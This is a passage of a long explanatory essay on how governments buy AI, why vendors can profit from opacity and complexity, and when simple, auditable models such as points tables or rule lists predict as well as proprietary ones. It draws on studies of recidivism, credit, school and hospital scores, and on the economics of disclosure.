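# Why AI vendors gain from opacity and complexity, and how procurement rules could reward systems that can be checked

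## What do governments buy when they buy AI, and what makes it opaque?

Most public bodies get their artificial intelligence through public procurement, the process by which governments buy goods and services from outside suppliers. The products include chatbots that answer residents' questions, gunshot detectors for the police, and scores that help officials decide whose case to look at first. Some use machine learning, in which software derives rules from past data. Others are little more than a weighted sum, and the buyer does not always learn which kind it has. A system is opaque when the public body that bought it, or the person whose case it handles, cannot find out how it reaches its outputs.

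Many local governments have to buy AI because they can't build it. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities had no capacity to develop AI.

US federal agencies' AI commitments have grown quickly. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, a May 2026 analysis by the Brookings think tank, found that agencies had obligated (legally committed) $7.2bn to AI contracts, up from $675m in 2024. The contracts' potential value, roughly what agencies would pay if they took up every option, rose from $4.6bn to $91.8bn. The Department of Defense holds 1,319 of the 1,743 contracts and 98.9% of the potential value, which leaves about $1bn for all other agencies combined (Dawson, Denford and Desouza, *Federal AI Spending in 2026*). Only 28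 of 441 federal agencies have an AI contract, according to *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026).

Totals like these depend heavily on what the analyst counts. The first paper in the series, Brookings' *Understanding artificial intelligence spending by the U.S. federal government*, counted contracts with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description. *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025), from the market-research service GovWin IQ, found $5.6bn in obligations over those three years, far above the Brookings figures, but growth of only 6%. Some of the later surge may therefore come from agencies writing "AI" into contracts they would once have described as software.

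The federal totals are also a poor guide to the systems that most affect ordinary people, because states and cities run much of the policing, schooling and welfare, and their contracts are smaller. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Governments Should Purchase AI to Ensure Fair, Transparent, and Accountable Use* (2026) reports a median value of about $1m for a set of more than 600 state contracts.

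### From need to renewal

The rules for these purchases are older than the technology, and a city buys a predictive model under the same rules it uses for a school bus. A purchase that follows the full process begins when staff define a need, and their wording can exclude some options. If an office asks for "an AI system to detect fraud" rather than a way to find the claims most likely to contain errors, it has ruled out a checklist before anyone bids.

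The buyer then issues a call for bids, in the US usually a request for proposals, which sets out the need and the results the buyer expects. Vendors reply in writing, and staff score the replies. In one past technology purchase that a procurement specialist showed Johnson and colleagues, ten employees each gave every vendor between 1 and 15 points on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications, then met to choose three vendors for a live demonstration. The tender scoring rule is the published formula that turns such points into a winner. Technical reviewers typically check security, ease of use and fit with the city's other software, but not whether the system predicts what it is supposed to, because in ordinary software review they assume that the programmers got that right.

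After scoring, the city awards the work. In some cities the council must approve every contract, which gives the public a chance to object. In others the council has no say. The city and the vendor then sign a contract that fixes the price, the period and each side's duties, such as who pays if somebody sues over bias. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor found that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

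Cities had to sign a contract before they could get past the vendor's paywall and use the system, and they seldom renegotiated afterwards. Several city employees told Johnson and colleagues that they regretted terms they had agreed to before the harms appeared.

Renewal is the last step and often the least examined. Vendors add AI features to broader technology contracts, and agencies acquire those features when they renew. The Federation of American Scientists analysed state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah, some of which run for a decade or more. It classed 77% of the provisions as boilerplate, and 5.3% dealt with transparency.

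### Routes around competition

Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches city governments by some other path. They base this on interviewees' accounts rather than a count of purchases, and their sample leaned towards large cities. However, the paths the interviewees described are specific.

The most common of these is the small purchase. Employees may use a government payment card at their own discretion for purchases below a certain price, which varies by city. *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025), another write-up of the same interviews, quotes one chief data officer: "We subscribe to a mountain of stuff on our credit cards." Free tools don't need a card. Pilots can cost very little (one city paid $5 for a trial of generative AI), and vendors sometimes discount them across government. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract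 with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) reports one such offer to US agencies, covering licences and pilots until September 2028.

A procurement director explained the price threshold as a way to triage risk, with more expensive projects getting closer review. That is sensible for school buses but works badly for software that costs little and has a large influence on decisions. Palantir, a data-analysis company, gave the New Orleans police its predictive policing software for free. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) reports that the deal therefore avoided the council debate a purchase would have required. Key officials did not know about the deal, and the public found out in 2018.

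Cities also "piggyback", which means they adopt a contract that another government has already negotiated. A state, for example, can bargain for a lower price and handle the compliance work. But the city usually accepts the contract as written, even if it lacks terms on access and testing.

Governments sometimes acquire AI without deciding to buy it. Vendors switch on new AI features in office software that a city already uses, often without notice, and the staff responsible for oversight learn of them when a user points them out. AI can also come with a service contract. One city hired a firm to grade its streets so that it could allocate construction money, and later discovered that the firm assigned the grades with a proprietary model.

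Large contracts can also avoid competition through direct award, where the buyer picks one supplier without inviting others to bid. *Palantir's no-bid pipeline just got bigger* (Wakeman, 2026) describes a $244m Pentagon memo that skipped the usual federal process for justifying such a choice.

The nearest thing to a count comes from Britain. Good Law Project, a group that campaigns and brings court cases, published it in November 2026, using data compiled by the procurement intelligence firm Sell to State. *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) reports that, since Labour took office in July 2024, public bodies had signed more than 280 AI deals worth over £500m with no competitive process, and another 42 with only limited competition. The law did not require a tender for 60% of the contracts in the data. More than a third were direct awards or had no published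 call for bids.

The count is wrong in both directions. It leaves out long-term agreements with pre-approved suppliers and includes only contracts whose descriptions contain words such as "AI" or "ChatGPT", so it misses a £240m Ministry of Defence award to Palantir. But its largest entry is a deal with two consultancies to train civil servants in AI, leadership and management, which is not really the purchase of an AI system. The £5,193,000 threshold that Good Law Project also complains about applies to defence "works", which in procurement law means construction. The threshold for councils is £207,720. The average deal is about £1.8m, so a minority of large awards probably accounts for most of the money.

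### Secrecy, inexperience and complexity

A full tender lets a buyer ask how a system works, but the vendor may not answer, or may give an answer the buyer cannot use. *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, a 2019 guide to data analysis, uses "black box" both for models too complicated for a person to understand and for models that are proprietary. The buyer's own lack of expertise is a third problem, and each of the three needs a different remedy.

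Legal secrecy is the clearest example. Vendors told cities that model weights, training data and even accuracy figures for different demographic groups were their intellectual property. Trade-secret law decides how far such claims hold up in court. The worry behind them is sometimes sincere. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four UK regulators, held workshops with 23 vendors and buyers in autumn 2022. DRCF's *Transparency in the procurement of algorithmic systems* records that some vendors feared a buyer with enough technical detail could rebuild the product. Buyers can still push back. One city had a policy that "proprietary" was not an acceptable answer to basic questions about performance, and its IT director turned a vendor away under it.

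Public bodies also withhold information. Under Britain's Procurement Act 2023, departments must publish their contracts within 90 days or state why they are withholding them. Amin (2026) reported in *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* that the Ministry of Defence had done neither for that contract.

Disclosure does little for buyers who cannot interpret what vendors tell them. A privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her department asked vendors for their R-squared, a measure of how closely a model fits the data, but had no idea whether the number was good. Vendors at the DRCF workshops recalled procurement teams asking "Does this solution contain an algorithm?" A bid can also misinform buyers even when everything in it is true and open. Some of the vendors at the workshops complained that competitors quote whichever metric makes their product look best, or test it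 on unusually easy data, such as faces photographed in ideal light for an age checker.

Disclosure and training do not remove the opacity that comes from complexity. Even if a vendor handed over every parameter of a large neural network, specialists could not trace why it scored one claim above another. A simple system can be just as opaque, because nothing stops a vendor from keeping even a ten-line formula confidential. A buyer who cannot see inside may not be able to tell a secret formula from a complex model, and the vendor can charge as much for the formula as for the model.

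### Four things a buyer might ask for

Suppose a benefits office has 10,000 open claims and enough staff to recheck 500. It wants to start with the claims most likely to contain an error. One bidder offers a table:

| What the file shows | Points |
|---|---|
| An earlier overpayment | 3 |
| A change of income in the past three months | 2 |
| Two or more missing documents | 2 |
| No review for over a year | 1 |

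Staff add up each claim's points and start with the highest scores. A claim with an earlier overpayment and missing documents gets 5. If the claimant can prove that the documents were never missing, anybody can see that the score should be 3. A rival bidder offers software that reads 200 fields from each file and gives the same claim 83 on a scale from 0 to 100, but the bidder doesn't disclose how the software calculates the score.

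The table is an interpretable model because a person can follow the whole calculation. The rival product is not interpretable, though its vendor may offer an explanation after the fact. For example, the screen might list "payment history" and "recent address changes" beside the 83 as the main factors. Such a list usually comes from a second calculation that approximates the model, so it can leave out what mattered, and the claimant cannot use it to work out what the score should have been. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that trying to explain black boxes is likely to perpetuate bad practice, and that designers should build interpretable models from the start. Doing so need not reduce accuracy, because simple models sometimes predict as well as complex ones.

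A system is auditable if an outsider has the access, records and rights needed to examine it. This depends more on the contract than on the mathematics. The 200-field score would be auditable if the office had secured the right for an examiner to run the software, inspect the training data and read the logs. The points table would be hard to audit if staff never recorded how many points each claim received.

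Verifiability concerns the vendor's claims. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers might earn trust, asks to what extent they make claims that others can assess. If the second bidder promises to find twice as many errors as random checks would, the office can test that without seeing inside the software. It can use a held-out test, which is a trial on data the vendor has never seen. The office takes 2,000 old claims that staff have already rechecked in full, hides the results, has each product rank the claims, and counts the errors among the top 100. The points table needs the same test, because being able to read it doesn't show that an earlier overpayment deserves three points.

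A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can pass such a test even though it is uninterpretable. Nobody can trace how its billions of parameters produce a summary of a claimant's letter, but the office can give it 300 old letters, have caseworkers mark the summaries and learn how often it gets a date or a sum wrong. Similarly, when the vendor of a gunshot detector supplied no performance evaluations, staff in one of the cities in the Johnson study devised their own measures and monitored the service themselves.

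The test result applies only to letters like those in the sample and to the version of the model that the office tried, which the vendor may replace next month. The test also produces only an error rate, so the office can't use it to explain to a claimant why their file was picked out.

An office might still choose the 200-field score, knowing it is opaque. If the score finds many more errors than the table, and the contract provides for tests and audits, the office is accepting some opacity in exchange for a better product. The purchase is harder to defend if the opacity was unnecessary, either because the table would have ranked the claims just as well or because the vendor could have opened its system at little cost and nobody asked it to.

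## When does a simpler, auditable model do as well?

When the data are ordinary records about people, such as their age, past convictions or missed payments, a short formula often predicts about as well as a complex product. Researchers have found this for rearrests, loans and family hardship, but it doesn't always hold. In a large comparison of hospital warning scores, one complex proprietary product clearly beat a free points table, while another lost to it.

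### Predicting rearrest

COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts and correctional agencies use to predict whether someone will commit another crime. Its secrecy led to the Loomis litigation in Wisconsin. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, compared the scores of 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the next two years.

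COMPAS takes in 137 facts about each person. Its predictions were right 65.4% of the time, according to *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of the study. The researchers built a model with logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts and converts the total into a probability. It was right 66.6% of the time with seven facts. With only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions, it did almost exactly as well as COMPAS.

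None of these figures is impressive. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) reran the comparison on 1,000 of the Broward County cases in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*. Police had rearrested 48% of those defendants, so always predicting "no rearrest" would have been right 52% of the time. COMPAS was right 65% of the time, and a new logistic regression 68%.

Most criticism of Dressel and Farid concerned another part of their study, in which untrained volunteers predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. In *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2018) objected that the volunteers saw only relevant facts and learned after every answer whether they had been right. Lin and colleagues largely confirmed the objection when they found that people did worse than algorithms on three other datasets. This doesn't undermine the finding that the two-fact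 formula did about as well as COMPAS, because the formula is also an algorithm.

The rejoinder makes two other points that matter more to a buyer. COMPAS collects many facts that can change, such as employment and drug use, but uses relatively few of them in the overall risk score. So "137 facts against two" probably exaggerates how complex the score is, and COMPAS may be closer to a secret formula than to a model too complex to follow. Holsinger and colleagues also note that agencies use such tools to plan treatment and supervision. A formula based on age and convictions doesn't help a probation officer decide whether somebody needs drug treatment. An agency could still buy the questionnaire for that purpose and calculate the risk with an open formula.

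The percentage of correct predictions can be misleading when the outcome is rare. In one of Lin and colleagues' datasets, only 11% of people were rearrested for a violent crime. COMPAS and the simple model were both right 89% of the time, the same as a rule that always predicts "no". Researchers therefore often report the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

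Ranking also showed that a simple formula could make good use of extra information. When Lin and colleagues gave their logistic regression ten more facts, on matters such as education and substance use, its yes-or-no accuracy hardly changed but its ranking improved. In one state, the half of the people it ranked as riskiest included 80% of those who later went back to prison, compared with 74% for an established risk tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised.

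### Three rules and a proof

Logistic regression still involves weights and decimals. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wanted something a person could apply without a calculator. Their algorithm, CORELS, produced this list from the Broward County data:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict rearrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
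- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
- Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

The list was right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%, which is a tie for practical purposes.

Older rule-learning programs choose one good rule at a time and can miss the best combination. CORELS searches the combinations without having to try them all. For each unfinished list, it calculates the lowest error that any longer version could reach, including a small penalty for each rule. If that figure is higher than the best complete list's so far, CORELS discards the unfinished list and all its longer versions. When the search ends, usually within about ten minutes, it has proved that no permitted list does better on the training data.

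That proof is useful even when the best possible list fits poorly. An agency that tries a few simple models and gets poor results can't tell whether simple models are inadequate or it didn't find a good one. With the proof, the agency knows in that case that no short list made from those conditions will fit its past data well. The proof doesn't cover other kinds of simple model, and the agency still has to test the list on new cases.

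Angelino and colleagues also warn that the lists ignore the difference in harm between false alarms and missed cases, and that nobody should treat them as policy. For example, the first rule predicts rearrest for a 19-year-old man with no record. Many courts would find that unacceptable, and any lawyer could spot it in seconds. A proprietary model might treat young men the same way without anyone outside the company noticing.

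### Loans, families and schools

In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran the Explainable Machine Learning Challenge, which required teams to build a complicated black box from lending data and then explain it. Rudin and Radin recount in We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* that one team instead submitted a model that people could read in full. The contest's wording, like that of a tender for "an AI system", left no room for a simple solution.

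The team's entry won a recognition award. It scores groups of related facts separately and then combines the group scores, much as older credit scorecards do. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) explains that this could be expected to work because each of the 23 facts about a borrower was already meaningful by itself, and most algorithms perform almost equally well on such data. The example is limited for the same reason. Somebody had already turned raw account histories into 23 sensible measures, and a buyer with only raw histories would have to pay for that work first.

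Rudin belonged to the FICO team and also helped to write CORELS, so a contest run by other people is a useful check. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) describes one. The organisers gave researchers data on 4,242 American families from the Fragile Families study, which has followed children born around 2000. The data included 12,942 variables for each family, covering birth to age nine. Teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, eviction, and whether the main carer had lost a job. They saw the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers withheld the rest for scoring.

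160 teams submitted valid predictions, many made with sophisticated machine learning. The organisers scored them on a scale where 0 means no better than predicting the average for everybody and 1 means perfect. The best entries reached about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A benchmark with four variables did only slightly worse than the winners and beat many other entries. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, plus the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was nine.

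The results from Salganik and colleagues suggest that technique wasn't the main obstacle to accurate prediction. The teams used very different methods, but their predictions resembled one another more than they resembled the truth, and they tended to go wrong on the same families. The size of the dataset may still have put complex models at a disadvantage, because about 2,100 training families is a small number for methods that have to sort through 12,942 variables. Salganik and colleagues also caution that government records may behave differently.

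Wisconsin offers a test with far more data. From 2012 to 2023 the state ran the Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each middle-school student to estimate the chance of graduating on time. The state built the system itself, so vendor secrecy was not a factor. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, found that the system ranked students reasonably well, with an AUROC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of the students it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with fewer than 70% of those it labelled high-risk.

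They then asked whether the state needed to score individuals at all. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as average maths scores and local income, and tested both on about 40,000 students. Wisconsin labels about 11% of students high-risk, so they compared the 11% that each model rated riskiest. The on-time graduation rate was 61% among the students the full model picked and 68% among those the school-and-district model picked.

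Whether a gap of seven points matters depends on how much help improves each student's chances. In a group of 4,400 students, the full model finds about 300 more who will not graduate on time. Perdomo and colleagues argue that this makes no difference to the result, because they assume that help raises any struggling student's chances by the same amount. If tutoring adds five points, the state gets 220 extra graduates from either list. But if tutoring instead works for one in eight of the students who would otherwise have failed to graduate, the full model's list yields about 215 extra graduates and the simpler list about 175. Perdomo and colleagues suggest that the students on the simpler list may respond better because they are closer to graduating, which is plausible but untested.

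A more obvious drawback of the school-and-district model, which the researchers acknowledge, is that it overlooks struggling students in good schools. It is also simple only in the data it needs. Both models are large collections of decision trees that nobody could follow by hand, so the study is evidence against collecting personal data, not for using points tables.

It is unclear whether Wisconsin gained much from its predictions anyway. Perdomo and colleagues compared students just above and just below the cut-off for the high-risk label. They estimated that the label raised on-time graduation by about five points, but the plausible range ran from a fall of two points to a rise of 12. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state never systematically recorded what schools did in response to the scores.

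### Why noise helps simple models

Statisticians have a name for the situation in which many different models fit the same data almost equally well. They call those models the Rashomon set, after the film in which several witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, define it as every model *f* in some family whose error is within a chosen margin θ of the best one:

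error(*f*) ≤ error(best model) + θ

If θ is 0.01, the set contains every model within one percentage point of the best. When the set is large and varied, it is likely to contain a simple model.

Records about people tend to produce large sets of models with nearly equal accuracy because the outcomes are noisy. Whether somebody repays a loan depends partly on whether their employer closes next spring, which the file doesn't show. If a complex model would be wrong in 10% of cases and a simple one in 12%, the simple model falls outside a one-point margin. If chance then reverses 30% of the outcomes, the complex model's error rises to 34% and the simple model's to 34.8%, because the reversals make some correct predictions wrong and some wrong ones correct. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.8, which puts the simple model inside the margin. In general, randomly reversing a share ρ of outcomes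 multiplies the gap by 1 − 2ρ.

Semenova and colleagues also argue that noise leads careful analysts to simpler models. Noise makes a model's errors more variable, so a model that fits its training data closely does worse on new cases. A careful analyst notices this and switches to a simpler family, for example decision trees with fewer levels. A larger fraction of the models in that family come close to the best, because adding levels increases the number of bad trees much faster than the number of good ones. The analyst then has a better chance of finding an even simpler model that works. The researchers proved the step about decision trees under certain assumptions and observed the pattern in 19 datasets. They cite estimates that between 8% and 38.5% of the outcomes in real datasets are wrong or random.

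The argument makes it likely, but not certain, that a good simple model exists. Models that are equally accurate overall can disagree about individuals, and Semenova and colleagues found that this disagreement tends to grow with noise. Two benefits offices could therefore buy equally accurate scoring models and recheck different claimants. A readable model doesn't remove that arbitrariness, but it does let a claimant see which rule the office chose.

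### Hospital alerts

Rudin, a co-author of the Semenova paper, went further in 2021 slides for the Philadelphia Fed, writing that most machine-learning methods are equally accurate on data in tables, including methods with very few parts. Hospital records are a hard test of that claim.

Hospitals use early warning scores to spot patients who are about to get much worse. The National Early Warning Score (NEWS) is a public table that assigns points for abnormal vital signs, which a nurse can add up on paper. In *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024) compared NEWS with five other scores across 362,926 hospital stays at seven sites in the north-eastern United States. They counted a patient as deteriorating if the patient died on the ward or moved to intensive care within 24 hours of a score.

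eCART, the Rothman Index and the Epic Deterioration Index are proprietary AI products. The other three scores are public points tables. The last column gives the share of moderate-risk alerts that were followed by deterioration.

| Score | Type | AUROC | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | Proprietary AI | 0.895 | 17.3% |
| NEWS2 | Public points table | 0.831 | 8.7% |
| NEWS | Public points table | 0.829 | 9.5% |
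| Rothman Index | Proprietary AI | 0.828 | 6.9% |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Proprietary AI | 0.808 | 6.3% |
| MEWS (an older table) | Public points table | 0.757 | 8.2% |

eCART won by a margin that would matter on a ward. At the moderate-risk level it flagged 41,540 fewer stays than NEWS and missed only 66 more deteriorations, out of roughly 14,000 that each score caught. Nurses would have had far fewer false alarms. NEWS did give earlier warning at that level, typically 31 hours ahead rather than 22. At the high-risk level eCART was better on every count: it caught 1,473 more deteriorations, flagged fewer patients and gave 11 hours' notice instead of eight.

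The other two products are harder to justify on this evidence. The Rothman Index tied with NEWS on ranking but raised more false alarms at the moderate level. Epic's index did worse than NEWS on both measures, and its high-risk alerts typically came only an hour before the patient deteriorated. Hundreds of hospitals use Epic's index, according to *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*.

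These results call for some caution. The authors' affiliations include AgileMD, the company behind eCART, and four of the nine also co-wrote the paper on its development, *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025). They calculated eCART and NEWS afterwards from stored records, whereas clinicians could see the Epic and Rothman scores at the time. If a doctor acted on an Epic alert and the patient recovered, the alert would count as false. Edelson and colleagues also cite two earlier studies, from Michigan and Vanderbilt, in which Epic's index appeared to beat NEWS, though those studies defined deterioration differently. The evidence against Epic's product is therefore mixed, and the eCART results need to be replicated by researchers with no stake in it.

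Even so, a lead of 0.06 in AUROC across this many patients is hard to put down to chance, and eCART led at all seven sites. This only partly refutes Rudin. Edelson and colleagues give two reasons for the lead. eCART uses a kind of model that handles interactions between measurements, and it has dozens of extra inputs, including trends such as the highest breathing rate in the past day. NEWS uses only current measurements. The comparison didn't include a simple model with those trends, so some of eCART's advantage may come from better data. But eCART was still the better choice for a hospital choosing among the products on sale, because none of them was a simple score that used those trends.

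Buyers could not judge quality from opacity here. Both products are complex, but their makers gave buyers very different grounds for trusting them. *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events* notes that Epic has not published its index's structure, parameters or training methods. The eCART team published a validation study, which a hospital can check against its own records.

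### Letters, photographs and newer models

The FICO result depended on facts that were each meaningful on their own. A single pixel in a photograph means nothing by itself, and a single word in a letter means little without the words around it, so the software has to learn which combinations matter. Nobody has a short formula for doing that, and no points table can summarise a claimant's letter, transcribe a hearing or answer a resident's question. Rudin maintains that researchers can build interpretable models even for images, but those are still neural networks, with parts designed so that people can inspect them.

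A public body can sometimes use an opaque model only for the task that needs one. A language model could read each claimant's letter and fill in a form with the date of the last payslip, any missing documents and any change of address. Staff can check the form against the letter, and the office can then rank the claims using a points table that a claimant can follow.

Newer software might also get more out of the same records. The Florida, FICO and Fragile Families comparisons predate tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many other tables, and large language models that can read a row of data as text. Neither can recover information that the records don't contain, so any gain should be smallest where chance decides most of the outcome. The old results are a good reason to include a simple model among the candidates, but they don't justify assuming that it will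 perform best.

### Checking before paying

Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to find out whether a complex model beats simple ones in their own setting, and whether the improvement is worth the money and effort needed to create, test and understand the model. The benefits office with 10,000 open claims and time to recheck 500 can check both before it signs a contract for the 200-field score.

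A buyer should begin with the data. If a caseworker could say what each field means and why it might matter, a simpler, auditable model is a realistic alternative. If the useful information is in letters or scans, it probably isn't, at least for the step of reading them. The simple model used for comparison also has to be well designed, because a vendor proves very little by beating a careless points table. NEWS and MEWS are both simple points tables, but MEWS came last in the hospital comparison by a wide margin.

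The office can gauge the noise by having two experienced caseworkers separately recheck the same 200 claims. If they disagree about 40 of them, the outcome the models are meant to predict is uncertain, and a claim of 95% accuracy deserves suspicion. That much disagreement also makes it more likely that a short table will come close to the best available model.

The size of the gap also matters. Suppose the office tests both products on its 2,000 old claims, and the 100 claims ranked highest by the table contain 30 errors, while the 100 ranked highest by the vendor's score contain 36. That 20% improvement could easily be luck, because it rests on a difference of only six errors. With ten times as many old claims and the same proportions, the result would be fairly solid. The office would then expect the vendor's score to find 30 more errors in each round of 500 rechecks. If correcting an error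 is worth $400 on average, those extra errors are worth $12,000 a round. The office can compare that with the extra whole-life cost, which includes the price, audits, changes and eventually leaving the vendor.

The harm from a mistake is harder to weigh, because high stakes can favour either a readable model or a more accurate black box. Rudin takes high stakes as a reason to insist on readable models, and would bar black boxes from some decisions where a readable model does as well. On a hospital ward, high stakes are a reason to use the more accurate score, since a missed patient may die. The cases differ in how quickly somebody can discover that the software is wrong. A nurse who gets a false alarm can check the patient. A defendant whom a score wrongly marks as dangerous may spend months in jail, and if the court releases nobody with that score, it will never find out who would have stayed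 out of trouble.

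## Why can a seller profit from a system buyers cannot check?

In the best-known economic model of a market where customers can't judge what they are buying, sellers lose along with buyers, because wary customers stop paying. Vendors profit from opacity only under further conditions, and public purchases of AI meet some of these conditions much better than others.

### Lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) uses the example of second-hand cars. An owner knows whether their car is good, but a buyer knows only the average quality of the cars on sale. Good cars and bad ones ("lemons") therefore sell for the same price, so owners of good cars tend to keep them.

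In the most extreme version, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times that, so every car should be sold. Suppose the price is 1. Only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell, so the average quality on offer is 0.5 and buyers will pay at most 0.75. If the price drops to 0.75, owners of cars with a quality above 0.75 also withdraw, the average falls to 0.375, and buyers will pay at most 0.56. At any price *p*, the average quality on offer is *p*/2, which is worth 3*p*/4 to a buyer. That is less than *p*, so nobody trades.

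AI vendors usually know more about their products than public buyers do, which is the main assumption of Akerlof's model. Yet the market hasn't collapsed, and US federal agencies' AI commitments have grown quickly. Either most of the products are good, or buyers have other ways to recognise quality, or they are less wary than the buyers in Akerlof's model.

Somebody who buys a defective car finds out within a few months, but buyers can't judge the quality of some products well even after using them. Economists call these products credence goods. Car repairs are a standard example, because a customer whose car runs again still doesn't know whether it needed the new part.

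Risk scores are often credence goods, meaning that their quality is hard for buyers to judge even after use. A benefits office that rechecks the 500 claims its software ranked highest, out of 10,000, learns how many of those contained errors. It learns nothing about the other 9,500, so it can't tell whether the software missed most of the errors. The office could find out by rechecking a few hundred claims at random, but it would then have to recheck that many fewer suspicious ones. How well a buyer can judge the scores therefore depends partly on how much effort it will put into testing them.

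*When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial market built to see how people behave in this position. Participants worked through three tasks, one of which was to spot fake hotel reviews. In each of 10 rounds, they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of them lemons. The researchers varied the number of lemons and what participants could see about each system. Some participants saw nothing, some saw the system's accuracy, and a third group, in the market with the most lemons, saw its accuracy and a data-quality score that showed how well it would cope with new cases.

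Without any information, participants used AI too little when lemons were rare and too much when they were common, and they improved only slightly with practice. The overuse is the opposite of the market collapse Akerlof described, because people kept choosing from a pool they would have done better to avoid. Accuracy figures alone helped enough to offset a doubling in the number of lemons. Participants who saw both figures avoided the lemons but delegated only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time. As a result, they earned about 20% less than they could have by delegating every decision.

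The participants were individuals making small decisions, and the researchers fixed the pool of systems, so the experiment can't show how vendors would respond. It does suggest that buyers don't become wary enough on their own to drive bad products out of the market.

### Why good sellers don't always prove it

A vendor with a good product can escape the lemons problem by showing that the product is good. In theory, this pushes other vendors to disclose too, a process economists call unraveling. Imagine four vendors whose software finds 90, 80, 70 and 60 of every 100 faulty claims. If all four stay silent, a buyer assumes the average, 75. The best vendor gains by publishing its 90. The average of the silent vendors is then 70, so the vendor with 80 publishes too. That leaves an average of 65, and the vendor with 70 follows. Only the worst vendor is still silent, so the buyer can infer that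 its software finds 60.

The argument holds only if sellers lose little by disclosing, buyers can verify what is disclosed, and buyers assume the worst about sellers who say nothing. These conditions are all hard to meet in AI procurement. Vendors fear that technical detail would let a rival rebuild their product. Buyers seldom have their own test data ready, so they can't easily tell whether a published score of 90 came from unusually easy cases. The theory also expects every buyer to treat silence as bad news, as the IT director did when turning away a vendor for answering "proprietary", but few buyers do.

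*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the last condition in a two-person laboratory game. A sender had private information and chose whether to reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and held back the rest. How much they held back depended on how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Hiding bad news worked because receivers were too optimistic about what they had not seen.

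Food labels show a similar pattern outside the laboratory. Erlei and colleagues review evidence that makers of healthier products volunteer nutritional information, that makers of less healthy ones often don't, and that compulsory labels change what people buy.

A vendor can also disclose information that is too vague to tell buyers much. In *Spin Doctors*, an experiment by Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), senders profited from vague messages because some receivers failed to ask why the messages were vague. Requiring precise messages made them easier to interpret, but fewer types of sender then chose to disclose.

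A public buyer can go further and make disclosure a condition of bidding. In *Complex Disclosure*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2022) studied whether requiring honesty is enough. Senders in their experiment had to report their private information truthfully, but could choose how complex to make the report. A vendor in the same position might write "finds 70 of every 100 faulty claims", or supply 40 pages of results by office and claim type, from which a patient reader could work out the 70.

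Senders chose complex reports more than half the time, and this paid off because receivers made systematic mistakes in reading them. If receivers had treated a complex report as a bad sign, senders would have gained nothing from complexity, and unraveling would have worked as before. Jin and colleagues suggest that receivers may not have realised that senders were using complexity strategically, or may have overestimated their own ability to work through it.

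A tender is much like this experiment, since vendors must answer the questions but can decide how. The city department that collected R-squared figures it couldn't interpret was in much the same position as the receivers. Unlike the receivers, a procurement team can hire a statistician or demand a single number, calculated in a way it specifies.

### When the seller chooses the complexity

Vendors choose how complex to make their products as well as their reports. In *Search, Obfuscation, and Price Elasticities on the Internet*, Ellison and Ellison (2009) studied small online shops that sold computer memory through Pricewatch, a price-comparison site. Easy comparison made customers extremely sensitive to price. If the retailer that supplied the sales data had raised the price of its cheapest modules by 1%, it would have lost roughly 20% of its sales of those modules.

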